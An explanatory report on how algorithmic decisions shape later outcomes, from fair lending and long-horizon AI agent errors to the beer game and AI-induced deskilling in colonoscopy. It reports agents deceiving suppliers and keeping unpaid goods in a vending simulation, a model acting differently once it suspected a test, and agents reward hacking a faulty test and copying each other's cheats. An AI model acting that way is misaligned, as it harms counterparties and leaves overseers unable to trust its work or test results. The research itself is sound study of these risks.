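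Expectations can also affect how hard people work to qualify. Microsoft Research gives the example of a university that admits students by test score, where qualified students in one group score above 1,200 and those in another score above 1,500. If the university sets the cutoff at 1,400, some qualified students in the first group can't get in, so fewer students in that group think preparing is worthwhile. The university then sees fewer qualified applicants in that range and raises the cutoff to 1,500, which discourages the group further. In the underlying economic model, helping the disadvantaged group with the cost of becoming qualified, such as school fees, always raised its long-run qualification rate. Setting a separate cutoff for each group sometimes made a low initial qualification rate permanent.

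Simulations of the long run disagree about whether gaps close:

- In *Algorithmic Tradeoffs in Fair Lending* (2025), a fairness rule narrowed the gap in approvals, but the weaker group's credit scores barely improved with or without it.
- *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Bisimulation Metrics* (2024) warns that a rule imposed at every step can widen the gap in credit scores.
- In *Systemic Fairness* (2023), the gap in approvals of creditworthy applicants shrank steadily. Good borrowers' scores rose and bad borrowers' fell, which made them easier to tell apart, so part of the improvement came from some people's decline.
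- In *Dynamic Modeling and Equilibria in Fair Decision Making* (2019), demographic parity at first harmed the advantaged group but eventually left both groups better off. An early test would have counted against it.

These studies make different assumptions about how people respond to decisions. *How Do Fair Decisions Fare in Long-term Qualification?* (2020) varied those assumptions and found that the same rule can reduce inequality or reinforce it. According to VentureBeat's *Researchers investigate whether fairness constraints mitigate bias in algorithms*, the rule helps if the "leg-up" from being accepted outweighs any loss of motivation from knowing that acceptance is easier.

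### Evidence from real loans

One field experiment in South Africa supports lending below the usual cut-off. A lender encouraged its loan officers to approve randomly selected applicants whom it would normally have refused. The sample was 787 people whom the officers considered potentially creditworthy, according to Innovations for Poverty Action. Karlan and Zinman (2010), in *Expanding Credit Access*, found that the loans brought borrowers significant net benefits across a wide range of outcomes, even at an interest rate of 200% a year. J-PAL reports that the loans were profitable, though much less so than the lender's ordinary loans. It also reports that borrowers felt more stress, while men had fewer symptoms of depression.

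Both sides gained, which is consistent with Valdrighi and colleagues' theory. But the experiment excluded the weakest applicants, so it can't show at what point further lending would start to do harm.

A high-cost lender in Britain assigned applications to loan officers at random, which let researchers compare similar applicants who did and didn't get a loan. In *High-cost debt and perceived creditworthiness*, Liberman, Paravisini and Pathania (2021) found that taking the loan lowered people's credit scores and reduced their later borrowing from banks, even though it didn't affect how well they repaid their debts. An earlier draft, *High-Cost Debt and Borrower Reputation* (2017), describes an immediate and permanent drop in the average applicant's score. There was no such effect for people whom lenders already considered high-risk.

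In the simulations, a loan affects the score only through repayment or default, but in Britain the loan itself lowered the score, apparently because other lenders took it as a sign of financial trouble. A bank that relied on those scores would conclude that the borrowers had become riskier when only their records had changed. The effect may be limited to expensive credit, but it shows that a score can be a poor measure of whether a loan helped.

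A lender could use its own records instead of assumed score changes. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (Weber, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) proposes a method that needs data on how past applicants fared, such as their savings two years after the decision. The method estimates the effects of a new policy by reweighting those results. If the old policy approved 20% of a certain kind of applicant and the new one would approve 60%, each approved applicant of that kind counts three times. The method recommends a new model only if the data give enough confidence that the model won't harm the group in question. Otherwise, it reports that it found no solution.

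This works only if the old policy sometimes approved the kinds of people the new one would approve. If the old policy used a fixed cut-off, it never approved anyone below it. The method also assumes that loans affect people the same way now as they did then. Weber and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is a particular problem for long-term effects, because the economy may have changed by the time a lender has measured them.

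## How errors build up when AI agents make long chains of decisions

An AI agent may make hundreds of decisions to finish a single job, whereas a lender usually makes one decision about each application and then waits for the outcome. Each of the agent's decisions builds on the results of earlier ones, and the number of these dependent steps is called the job's horizon. An agent that rarely makes a mistake on any one step can still fail most long jobs, so tests on short tasks can be a poor guide to how it will perform on long ones.

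### If every step carries the same risk

If an agent gets each step right with probability r, independently of the other steps, and a single error makes the whole task fail, its chance of success over H steps is r^H.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | Steps at which success falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | 7 |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | under 0.01% | 69 |
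| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 6,932 |

The last column uses a formula from *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025), in which the success rate falls to s after about ln(s)/ln(r) steps, where r is the accuracy per step. Raising r from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one percentage point to the score on a single-step test, but it lets the agent take ten times as many steps before it is more likely to have failed than not. Sinha and colleagues argue that slowing progress on short tests can therefore hide fast progress on long tasks.

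Real agents can do better or worse than these assumptions imply. If an agent that is 99% reliable per step catches and undoes nine out of ten of its errors, its effective reliability is 99.9% per step, and its chance of completing 100 steps successfully rises from 37% to 90%. But an error can also make the next one more likely.

### Mistakes that lead into unfamiliar situations

The classic analysis of such errors comes from imitation learning, in which a model learns to act by copying an expert's recorded decisions. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell proved in 2010 that the harm from the model's errors can grow with the square of the number of decisions in the chain.

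Imagine a model that learns to steer from recordings of good drivers, who stay near the middle of the lane. In that position, it makes a mistake with probability ε at each step. But one mistake takes the car towards the edge of the road, where the recordings contain no examples, and the model may then go wrong at every remaining step. The first mistake comes at any given step with a probability of at most ε, and it can spoil that step and all the later ones. Adding up over all the steps gives an expected number of wrong steps of at most

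ε × (H + (H − 1) + … + 1) = εH(H + 1)/2

If ε is 0.1%, this limit is about 5 wrong steps in a drive of 100 steps and about 20 in a drive of 200. A model that always recovered immediately would average only 0.1 and 0.2 wrong steps, respectively.

The squared term disappears if the model can recover from its mistakes. If each mistake spoils at most u steps, the expected number of wrong steps is at most uεH, which grows only in proportion to the horizon. In 2011, Ross, Bagnell and Geoffrey Gordon published a training method meant to teach this kind of recovery. The model acts, an expert records the right action for each situation the model reached, and the model trains on those situations as well. The method needs an expert who will keep providing answers, and it can't help with irreversible mistakes.

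### Models that continue their own mistakes

A language model has a similar problem because it usually rereads its earlier steps before taking the next one. To study this, Sinha and colleagues designed a task that requires no planning. They gave models a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. Each turn, the model received one word and had to add that word's number to a running total.

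Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time. But when they had to answer without writing out any reasoning, even the best, Qwen3-32B, made an error within 15 turns more than half the time. With a constant accuracy of 99% per step, it would have had an 86% chance of completing those turns without an error.

Accuracy may fall over a long task because a longer history is harder to read, or because the errors in it lead to more errors. Sinha and colleagues separated these two effects by replacing the models' earlier answers with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of errors. When the history was fully correct, very large models were still almost perfect at turn 100. The models became less accurate as the share of errors rose, and making them larger did not prevent this. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning. It likely happens because models train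 mostly by predicting how a text continues, and a text full of wrong answers tends to continue with more of them.

Models that reason before they answer did not have this weakness. The Qwen3 reasoning models were just as accurate at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. They could also handle far longer chains. GPT-5 added up 2,176 numbers in one go with a success rate of at least 80%, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If errors were independent, GPT-5's result would mean about one error in 10,000 steps.

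Adding numbers is much simpler than most work, so this task can show that a model is unreliable but not that it is ready for a real job. Sinha and colleagues also reviewed other researchers' notes on failed runs in three more realistic tests, including web shopping and general research questions. They judged that between 20% and 48% of the failures resembled self-conditioning, such as when an agent kept rephrasing the same search. They acknowledge that deciding which steps in such runs were correct is a matter of judgement.

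### Faster decay than the formula predicts

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) measured success at different horizons in 10,664 runs. The nine models were old or small, and included GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3, so the results are limited evidence about the best current agents. They are still useful for studying how success declines as the horizon grows.

In the most realistic task, the agent had to follow a hidden chain of nodes, inspecting each one to find the next. Seven of the nine models always succeeded at two steps, but at 16 steps none succeeded more than a third of the time. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded 100% of the time at four steps, 87% at eight and 13% at 16. If steps failed independently, 87% at eight steps would imply 76% at 16, so testing only up to eight steps would not have predicted the drop.

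These figures are rough. All the rates are multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests about 15 runs for each, and one model did better at 16 steps than at four. Mittal concludes that r^H describes the decay best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. But the formula assumes constant accuracy per step, and in long runs that accuracy fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last.

Mittal also projects a success rate of 42% over eight steps from an average reliability of 61% per step. That does not follow, since 0.61^8 is about 2%. The higher figure may come from averaging over tasks of very different difficulty. If an agent never failed on half of its tasks and got only 22% of steps right on the other half, its average reliability would be 61% per step, and it would complete about 50% of eight-step tasks. Readers can't use an average like this to predict how a particular agent will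 do on a particular task.

Sinha and colleagues found that models without reasoning lasted longer when they saw only the most recent turns, while Mittal found that shortening the history made success fall faster. The results probably differ because the tasks did. Sinha and colleagues had models update a running total, which requires only the latest total, so older turns could only mislead them. Mittal thinks the shortened histories had lost earlier reasoning that the agents still needed.

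Mittal recommends checking individual steps, which can catch an error long before the job fails. *Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild* (Pandey, 2026) describes a case in which such checks missed an error. A data system matched a client to the wrong one of two nearly identical records, and the next steps fetched the wrong profile and applied the risk rules to it. Every step was correct given its input and passed its own check, and nobody noticed the error for several days. This is one practitioner's account, with no figures on how often such errors occur, but it suggests that at least some checks need to compare the work with a source outside the chain.

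### A vending machine over a simulated year

In a business, few steps have a single right answer. An agent orders stock, waits for it to arrive and learns from later sales whether the order was sensible. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tests agents on decisions like these. An agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day to operate a vending machine. It finds suppliers, emails them orders, stocks the machine and sets prices. Simulated sales depend on the price, the weekday, the season, the weather and the range of products.

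Each task is easy on its own, but every model had runs that went badly wrong. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average final net worth was $2,218, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task. Its worst run ended at $476. In its shortest run, it treated an order as delivered before the goods had arrived, and so couldn't stock the machine. It then decided the business had failed and announced its closure. When the account was still charged the $2 fee, it tried to contact the FBI.

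The original mistake was trivial, since the agent only had to wait for the delivery. Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between such breakdowns and when the agent's memory filled up. On average, every model stopped selling before its run ended.

The successor test, described on Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* page, lasts a simulated year and is harder. Suppliers may overcharge or try to cheat the agent, deliveries arrive late, trusted firms go out of business and customers demand refunds. The score is the bank balance at the end, averaged over several runs. The leaderboard and Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) give these results for recent models:

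| Model | Developer | Average balance after a year |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | $15,515 |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI | $14,428 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | $11,182 |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | $10,537 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | $9,235 |

According to Andon Labs, the best models tend to stay equally active all year and show no sign of getting worse. They therefore no longer have the breakdowns that ended so many runs in 2025, at least over a simulated year. The agents still earn much less than they could. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page cites an Andon Labs estimate that a good human strategy could make about $63,000 in the year, four times the best model's balance. Nobody seems to have earned that amount in the simulation, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

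A high balance can also come from conduct that would later harm a real business. Andon Labs reports that Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 all deceived suppliers. Opus 5.5 invented price histories to bargain with, and GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for. A real supplier might sue or stop delivering, perhaps only after the profitable year had ended.

Some models can tell that they are in a test. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news item on a post by Andon Labs, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 recalled details from the paper on the benchmark. When a supplier went bankrupt, the model suspected a trap, placed only small orders, missed the wholesale discounts and came 12th. Its suspicions were partly correct, because the designers had built in dishonest and failing suppliers. But its ranking may reflect how it behaves in a test more than how it would run a shop.

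### Twenty machines and a textbook rule

The only baseline for the vending-machine scores is a guess about human performance. *AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead compares agents with a fixed rule that sets stock levels using standard inventory formulas and adjusts prices by trial and error. The agent runs 20 machines from one warehouse for 180 simulated days, starting with 40,000 yuan. Orders take three days to arrive, stock expires, and each visit to a machine costs 35 yuan. The researchers based demand on six months of sales records from a real operator, but they had to assume how customers respond to prices.

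| Manager | Average final assets (thousand yuan) |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 309 |
| Fixed rule | 211 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 148 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 134 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 103 |
| Kimi K3 | 92 |

All 15 runs by AI agents made money, so every one would have passed a test of profitability alone. Only GPT-6.1 Sol beat the rule, and it did so in all three of its runs.

Shi and colleagues compared days 16 to 45 with days 136 to 165 and found that assets grew more slowly in the later period in 13 of the 15 runs, even though the agents had had more time to learn what sells. Several agents did improve on particular measures, such as waste. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash earned a higher gross profit in the later period, but extra spending on storage and visits cancelled most of the gain. Demand and stock also changed over the 180 days, so the slowdown doesn't prove that the agents' decisions got worse.

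The logs contain some clearer examples of agents failing to learn. On day 163, GLM-5.3-Flash tried to send four units of a product to each of several machines when only three units were left. It corrected the plan, then made the same four impossible requests on day 168. Kimi K3 placed the same order for 21 products six times in five weeks, although some of them had not sold at all during that period. It also bought 80 more units of one product when it already had 2,158 in the warehouse. These agents kept working rather than collapsing like the early vending-machine runs, but they repeated poor decisions because nothing they learned the first time changed what they did the next time.

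### Real businesses, judged after three days

In *Andon Labs' Make Me a Million-Bench*, agents started businesses and sold to real customers. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each launched five businesses on 30 November 2026, with $1,000 for each business and no human help. All 15 businesses lost money (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*).

| Model | Sales by its five businesses | Average loss per business |
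|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

GPT-6.2 Astra sold nothing but came first because it spent the least. An agent that did nothing would have beaten it. Most new businesses have to spend money before they earn any, so a ranking by profit after 77 hours favours inactivity and can't show which of these businesses would have made money within a year. Claude Fable 5.2's 11 sales may be the more promising result, but they are too few to tell.

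### Whether the decay has gone or moved

The strongest models of autumn 2026 often finish software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more, so they can sustain much longer chains of decisions than the models in these earlier studies. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing firm, uses simulated projects that last several weeks and contain many linked tasks. GPT-6 Astra scored about 90 Elo points higher than its predecessor on these projects. Under the usual Elo formula, that means winning about 63% of comparisons between the two, which is solid progress but leaves plenty of room for failure.

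Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own office and that none met the standard it expects of employees. The six included the top two models on Epoch AI's general capabilities index. One of those two, Claude Fable 5.2, also came 12th at running a vending machine.

None of these figures shows success step by step, so we can't tell from them whether the newest models still follow a curve like r^H with a much higher r, or whether they correct enough of their errors to avoid that decline. The business tests suggest that the typical failure has changed. In early 2025, agents often stopped making sensible decisions partway through a run. The best agents now keep going to the end, but a weak strategy that they don't revise limits their results. Longer runs alone won't reveal this failure, so testers also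 need a baseline, such as the fixed rule in the AutoVend study.

### How cheating spreads between agents

Companies increasingly have agents work in teams where one agent's output becomes another's input. A mistake or a bad habit can then pass between agents as well as from one step to the next. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Sumer Vaid, 2026) tested this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The bad habit it studied was reward hacking, which means cheating on a task to pass an automated check.

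The agents had to solve programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong, so correct code always failed it. Their instructions were to avoid any workaround and to report a task they couldn't complete. An agent counted as cheating if it wrote code to produce the wrong answer the faulty test required. Among agents working alone, 7% cheated.

Other agents worked in teams of 4 or 16 and could read the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round. The system marked code as accepted if it passed the tests. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

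The contrast between 94% and 7% is striking, but part of it comes from the instructions. Agents in teams read a sentence saying that code would be accepted if it passed the tests. When agents working alone read the same sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. A fairer comparison keeps the instructions the same and changes only the number of accepted cheats in the shared record:

| Model | No accepted cheat | One | Three |
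|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

A single example changed what most agents did, and for GPT-4.1 the change was almost as large as in the main result. The exception was Claude Opus 5.5, which reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

Vaid suggests that the label may act as permission, or that the cheat may show agents how to pass a test that honest code can't. Both explanations seem to matter. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%, which supports the first. But many agents copied even rejected cheats, which supports the second. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still cheated. Rejecting a cheat therefore doesn't reliably stop other agents from copying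 it if they can still read the code.

Agents were more likely to cheat despite an honest agent's warning in the team chat once the record showed that a cheat had been accepted. In that case 82% cheated, compared with 20% when the record didn't say whether the cheat had been accepted.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours and one planted agent always cheated. The cheat was not labelled as acceptable. On the first problem, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds, but to only 12% when honest agents posted warnings. The cheating did not carry over to the next problem, on which all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Within a single conversation, however, 70% of agents who had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat on a new problem, compared with 32% of those who had not.

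A developer who tested agents one at a time could badly underestimate this risk. Suppose each agent in a team of 16 has a 7% chance of cheating unprompted. Testing single agents would lead the developer to expect about one agent per team to cheat. But the chance that at least one agent cheats is 1 − 0.93^16, or 69%. If the system accepts that first cheat and 94% of the other agents copy it, nearly every agent will cheat in about two-thirds of teams. Testing agents with a shared record that already contains an accepted cheat would reveal the problem before deployment.

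How often this happens in practice is unknown. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test that honest agents could not pass. The models may also rank differently in other settings. Vaid cites another 2026 study in which an earlier Claude model, Opus 4.7, copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

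## How the people who use AI advice change

People also change when they work with an AI system for months or years. A loan officer who has used a risk score for two years has seen some of its forecasts come true, has got used to trusting or overruling it, and may have had little practice at judging applicants alone. If the officer's judgement has improved or declined, the bank's decisions will change even though its model is the same.

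### The beer distribution game

Managers struggled to learn from delayed results long before they had AI advice. The best-known demonstration is the beer distribution game, a role-playing exercise developed at MIT. Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Customers buy beer from the retailer, who orders from the wholesaler, and so on up to the factory, which brews it. Each week, each player decides only how much to order. Storing a case costs $0.50 a week, and each case that a player owes a customer costs $1 a week. An order takes at least three weeks to arrive, even if the supplier has plenty of beer. The players may not talk to each other, and only the retailer sees how much beer customers want.

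*Modeling Managerial Behavior* (Sterman, 1987, a working paper that appeared in a journal in 1989) analysed 11 games with 44 students and executives. Customers ordered four cases a week at first and eight from week 5 onwards. Yet the factory's orders rose to an average peak of 32 cases a week, and players went from long backlogs to excess stock. The average team's costs were $2,028. A simple ordering rule with well-chosen settings, using only the information the players had, would have cost $204.

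Sterman found that a rule of this kind explained most of the variation in the players' orders:

order = expected demand + α × (target − stock − β × beer already on its way)

Here α is the share of a shortfall that the player tries to correct each week, and β is the share of the incoming beer that the player takes into account. The best value of β is 1, but the players averaged 0.34.

Suppose a factory is 30 cases of beer short, orders two-thirds of the shortfall each week and waits three weeks for new beer to arrive. If the manager ignores the beer on its way, the factory orders 20 extra cases three weeks in a row, or 60 in total, which is twice what it needs. If the manager counts that beer, the factory orders 20, 7 and 2 extra cases, or 29 in total. One of Sterman's players ignored the beer on its way, ordered up to 50 cases a week and ended up with 69 in stock. A lender that keeps tightening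 its rules before it sees the effect overshoots for the same reason.

### Why the players blamed their customers

After each game, the players drew what they thought customer demand had been. Most drew demand rising to a peak of 12 to 40 cases a week and then falling. They blamed customers for swings that their own orders had caused, and many thought better forecasts would have helped.

Sterman points out that even a perfect forecast won't stop a manager who ignores incoming stock from ordering too much, so a company that makes this mistake won't fix it by buying an AI forecasting tool. Croson and Donohue (2006), in *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, came close to testing this. They made sure all the players knew the distribution of customer demand, and orders still swung more widely the further the players were from the customer, a pattern called the bullwhip effect.

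Fu and Gonzalez found that people got significantly better at the game with practice. Each game takes about 90 minutes and starts from the same position. But a lender that waits two years for each result gets only five rounds of practice in a decade, and the economy may be different in each.

### Feedback that teaches the wrong lesson

The psychologist Robin Hogarth distinguished between "kind" settings, where feedback is accurate and reliable, and "wicked" ones, where it is missing or biased. *Is teaching a 'wicked' game?* (Didau, 2015) quotes Hogarth's example of a kind setting, a meteorologist who soon finds out whether each forecast was right. Hogarth's example of a wicked setting is an emergency room, where patients go home or move to another ward and the physician may never learn how they fared.

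Misleading feedback can be worse than none. *The Two Settings of Kind and Wicked Learning Environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) describes a New York physician of the early 20th century who was famous for spotting typhoid early. He felt his patients' tongues before predicting the disease, and his predictions kept coming true because his hands were spreading the infection. Each new case would have made him more confident in his method.

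AI advice can also mislead the person who follows it. If a doctor acts on an alarm for low blood pressure and the patient stays stable, the doctor may conclude that the alarm was false and respond more slowly to the next one. A loan officer who follows a score finds out which approved borrowers default but never which refused applicants would have repaid. Over the years, the officer may therefore grow more confident in the score without learning whether that confidence is justified.

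### Language models as players

Several recent studies replace the human players with language models. In *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (Jiang, Hong and colleagues, 2026), models from DeepSeek and OpenAI also produced the bullwhip effect, even though demand followed a fixed, known pattern. Their orders typically swung about as much as people's did in earlier experiments, but they placed far fewer extreme orders. Sharing information about stock along the chain made their orders steadier.

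In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) compared AI models with teams drawn from more than 100 students. Without any special help, a small reasoning model, Qwen-3 4B, had 77% lower costs than the students, and in its best set-up its costs were 80% lower. If the students played as badly as Sterman's teams, whose costs were ten times the benchmark, even costs 80% lower would still be twice the benchmark.

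The models were also unreliable. Over 30 games with identical demand, GPT-5 mini's average cost was 3,927, but its worst game cost 8,644. Small differences in early orders changed stocks and backlogs, which changed later orders, so the games diverged over time. Taking a majority vote over 100 answers for each order didn't help, which suggests that the models lacked a sound ordering policy and weren't just noisy. Telling the models about stock already on its way helped little and often made the swings worse, so missing information wasn't their only problem. A cap on spending lowered GPT-5 mini's costs by 25%, and further training on the costs of the whole supply chain improved reliability most.

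### Accurate warnings that raised costs

A prediction can be accurate and still lead to worse decisions. *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings* (Joo, Cheon and Lee, 2026) added a port to the game, between the factory and an importer. A week before a typhoon's expected arrival, players received a warning that the port had a 50% chance of closing for three days. Four days later, an update raised the chance to 70% or lowered it to 30%. The game was designed so that these probabilities were correct.

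The researchers ran each chain with and without warnings on the same ten patterns of demand:

| Who placed the orders | Cost with no warning and the port open | Effect of warnings on expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Simple ordering rule | 593 | −2 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 618 | +17 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 686 | +26 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 852 | +62 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1,051 | +169 |
| Rule based on Sterman's players | 1,284 | −6 |

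All four models did better than the rule based on human players and worse than the simple rule. On average, the warnings raised costs for every model, though the increase was statistically clear only for the two Claude models. Even when the port closed, no model measurably benefited from the warning.

Three of the four models overreacted. Opus 5.5 ordered more than three times as much extra stock as the simple rule called for. In most chains, the retailer and the wholesaler stocked up too, although their goods didn't come directly through the port. When Joo and colleagues had every company stock up under the simple rule, the other companies' orders drained the importer's stock before the port closed, when the importer needed it most. The models ran with low reasoning effort, so they might do better with more.

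In these studies, the models place the orders themselves. In *Socratic Iterative Reasoning* (Boussioux, Chen and colleagues, 2025), people guided a model's reasoning in the game. Neither arrangement shows how well a manager would order with a model's advice, which is closer to how banks and hospitals use AI. If the manager ignores incoming stock and the model overreacts to warnings, the manager could order even more.

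### Small biases that grow

People can also adopt the biases of the AI systems they use. Glickman and Sharot (2024) tested this in experiments with 1,401 participants in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*.

In the main experiment, 50 people each looked at 100 sets of 12 faces, for half a second per set, and judged whether the faces were on average more happy or more sad. Exactly half of the sets were more sad, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. The researchers then trained a neural network on these answers, and it answered "more sad" 65% of the time. The same kind of network was 96% accurate when they trained it on correct answers.

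The network exaggerated the bias because people's answers were inconsistent. When a label is hard to predict from the faces, the network does best by guessing the more common one. In an extreme test, the researchers trained it on random labels, 53% of which were "more sad", and it answered "more sad" every time. That matches 53% of the labels, the most any strategy can be expected to match.

New participants then judged 300 sets of faces. Each time, they gave their own answer, saw a partner's answer and could change theirs. The partner was either the biased network or people from an earlier stage, and the researchers sometimes misled participants about which it was. Each group had 50 people:

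| Source of the partner's answers | What participants were told | "More sad" in the first 50 trials | "More sad" in the last 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 50.7% | 61.4% |
| AI | Another person | 50.5% | 55.3% |
| People | AI | 49.0% | 54.6% |
| People | Another person | No significant change over time | No significant change over time |

These figures are for the first answers, which participants gave before they saw the partner's, so their own judgement had shifted and they weren't just copying. A test that stopped after 50 trials would have found almost no bias in any group.

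The network's answers shifted participants' judgement less than half as far when participants thought the answers came from a person. Participants who knew their partner was an AI changed their answer in 33% of disagreements, compared with 11% for those who knew their partner was a person. The human partners also had less bias to pass on than the network, as they answered "more sad" only about 55% of the time.

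### When the advice is accurate

The same process can improve people's judgement. In a second experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots were travelling to the right. An accurate algorithm cut their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points. An algorithm that overstated the figure by about 25 points raised their own average bias from 0.6 to 2.7 points. In follow-ups with 50 people each, both effects grew with exposure.

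People thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, though the two had influenced them equally. So an organisation can't rely on asking its staff whether an AI tool is biasing them.

A third experiment used pictures from Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator. When the researchers asked it for photos of financial managers, 85% of the results showed white men. After seeing these pictures, participants chose a white man as the most likely financial manager 38% of the time, up from 32%. A control group, which saw abstract patterns, showed no such increase.

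Glickman and Sharot tested each half of the feedback loop they describe, but not the whole loop, because they didn't retrain the network on the answers of people it had already influenced. They also didn't test how long the bias lasted. Participants saw their partner's answers but not the correct ones, which probably made it easier for the bias to spread. A loan officer who waits two years to learn who defaults similarly works without the correct answers in the meantime.

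Such a shift would weaken human review, which many organisations rely on to catch an AI system's mistakes. Suppose a model wrongly recommends 100 loans a year, and an officer at first rejects 40 of them. If the officer's judgement moves towards the model's and the officer rejects only 20, bad loans rise from 60 to 80 a year. The officer and the model also agree more often, which a manager might mistake for an improvement in the model.

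Reliance can also grow for reasons unrelated to accuracy. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* cites a 2026 finding by Cheng and colleagues that flattering answers increased people's trust in AI models and dependence on them.

### Colonoscopy without the software

People may also lose a skill they no longer practise. Most of the direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. One small study found that doctors moved their eyes around the screen less when they used it.

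*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of four centres in Poland that had introduced such software. The study compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without the software in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The share in which they found an adenoma fell from 28.4% of 795 procedures to 22.4% of 648. If the software's introduction caused the drop, the doctors found adenomas in about 6 fewer patients per 100 than they otherwise would have, a reduction of about a fifth.

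The study was observational, so something else may have caused the drop. The patients may have differed between the two periods, for instance if doctors later used the software for those most likely to have adenomas and examined the rest without it. The review also mentions seasonal variation and other trends over time. The statistical evidence for a drop is fairly strong, but the size of the drop is uncertain (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points). The review found no other direct evidence of this kind of skill loss.

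### Studies that found no loss

A longer trial in Norway found no lasting change. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies between 2021 and 2025. Each doctor worked first without the software, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the share of procedures in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

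| Doctors | Before | With the software | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps with the software. But after allowing for differences between patients, the researchers found no significant change between the first and last periods in either group. For the experienced doctors, the 95% confidence interval for the change in the odds of finding a polyp ran from a 24% fall to a 12% rise. The Polish study estimated a 31% fall in the odds of finding an adenoma. A lasting loss that large therefore looks unlikely in the Norwegian group, though a smaller one is possible.

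The studies could both be right for two reasons. First, the experienced Norwegian doctors did no better with the software than without it. If they paid little attention to it, they had no reason to lose their skills. Second, the Polish study measured unaided work during months when the doctors were also using the software, while the Norwegian trial measured it after they had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may be temporary. That would reassure a hospital that planned to stop using the software, but a hospital that keeps it and sometimes has to work without it is closer to the Polish situation.

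They also describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which detection rates without the software held steady after its introduction. This contradicts the Polish result more directly, because these doctors also worked both with and without the software. But doctors tend to improve with experience, and over three years this could hide a loss of skill. The Norwegian trial has the same problem. Some of its less experienced doctors also did very few procedures in the last period, and one did only 14.

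Learning with the software might even help beginners. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had trained with it did better afterwards on measures of quality. But the study included only six doctors, so differences in ability could explain the result.

None of these studies randomly assigned doctors to work with or without the software for months, which would be the best way to separate its effect from ordinary changes over time. Loss of skill is a plausible risk supported by one worrying result, and the studies that found no loss are too few and too small to rule it out.

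### What a one-session comparison misses

Researchers often evaluate AI advice by comparing how well people do alone, how well the AI does alone and how well they do together. If the comparison is made in one session, participants haven't yet received any delayed results, their judgement has had little time to move towards the AI's, and their unaided skill has not yet declined.

Comparisons of procedures with and without AI have a similar limit, even when they cover many sessions. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy improves adenoma detection rates in routine colonoscopy practice*, trainees found adenomas in 51.5% of 33 procedures with AI and 27.2% of 81 without it. The difference suggests that the software helped them at the time, but doesn't show how well they would work without it after a year of use.

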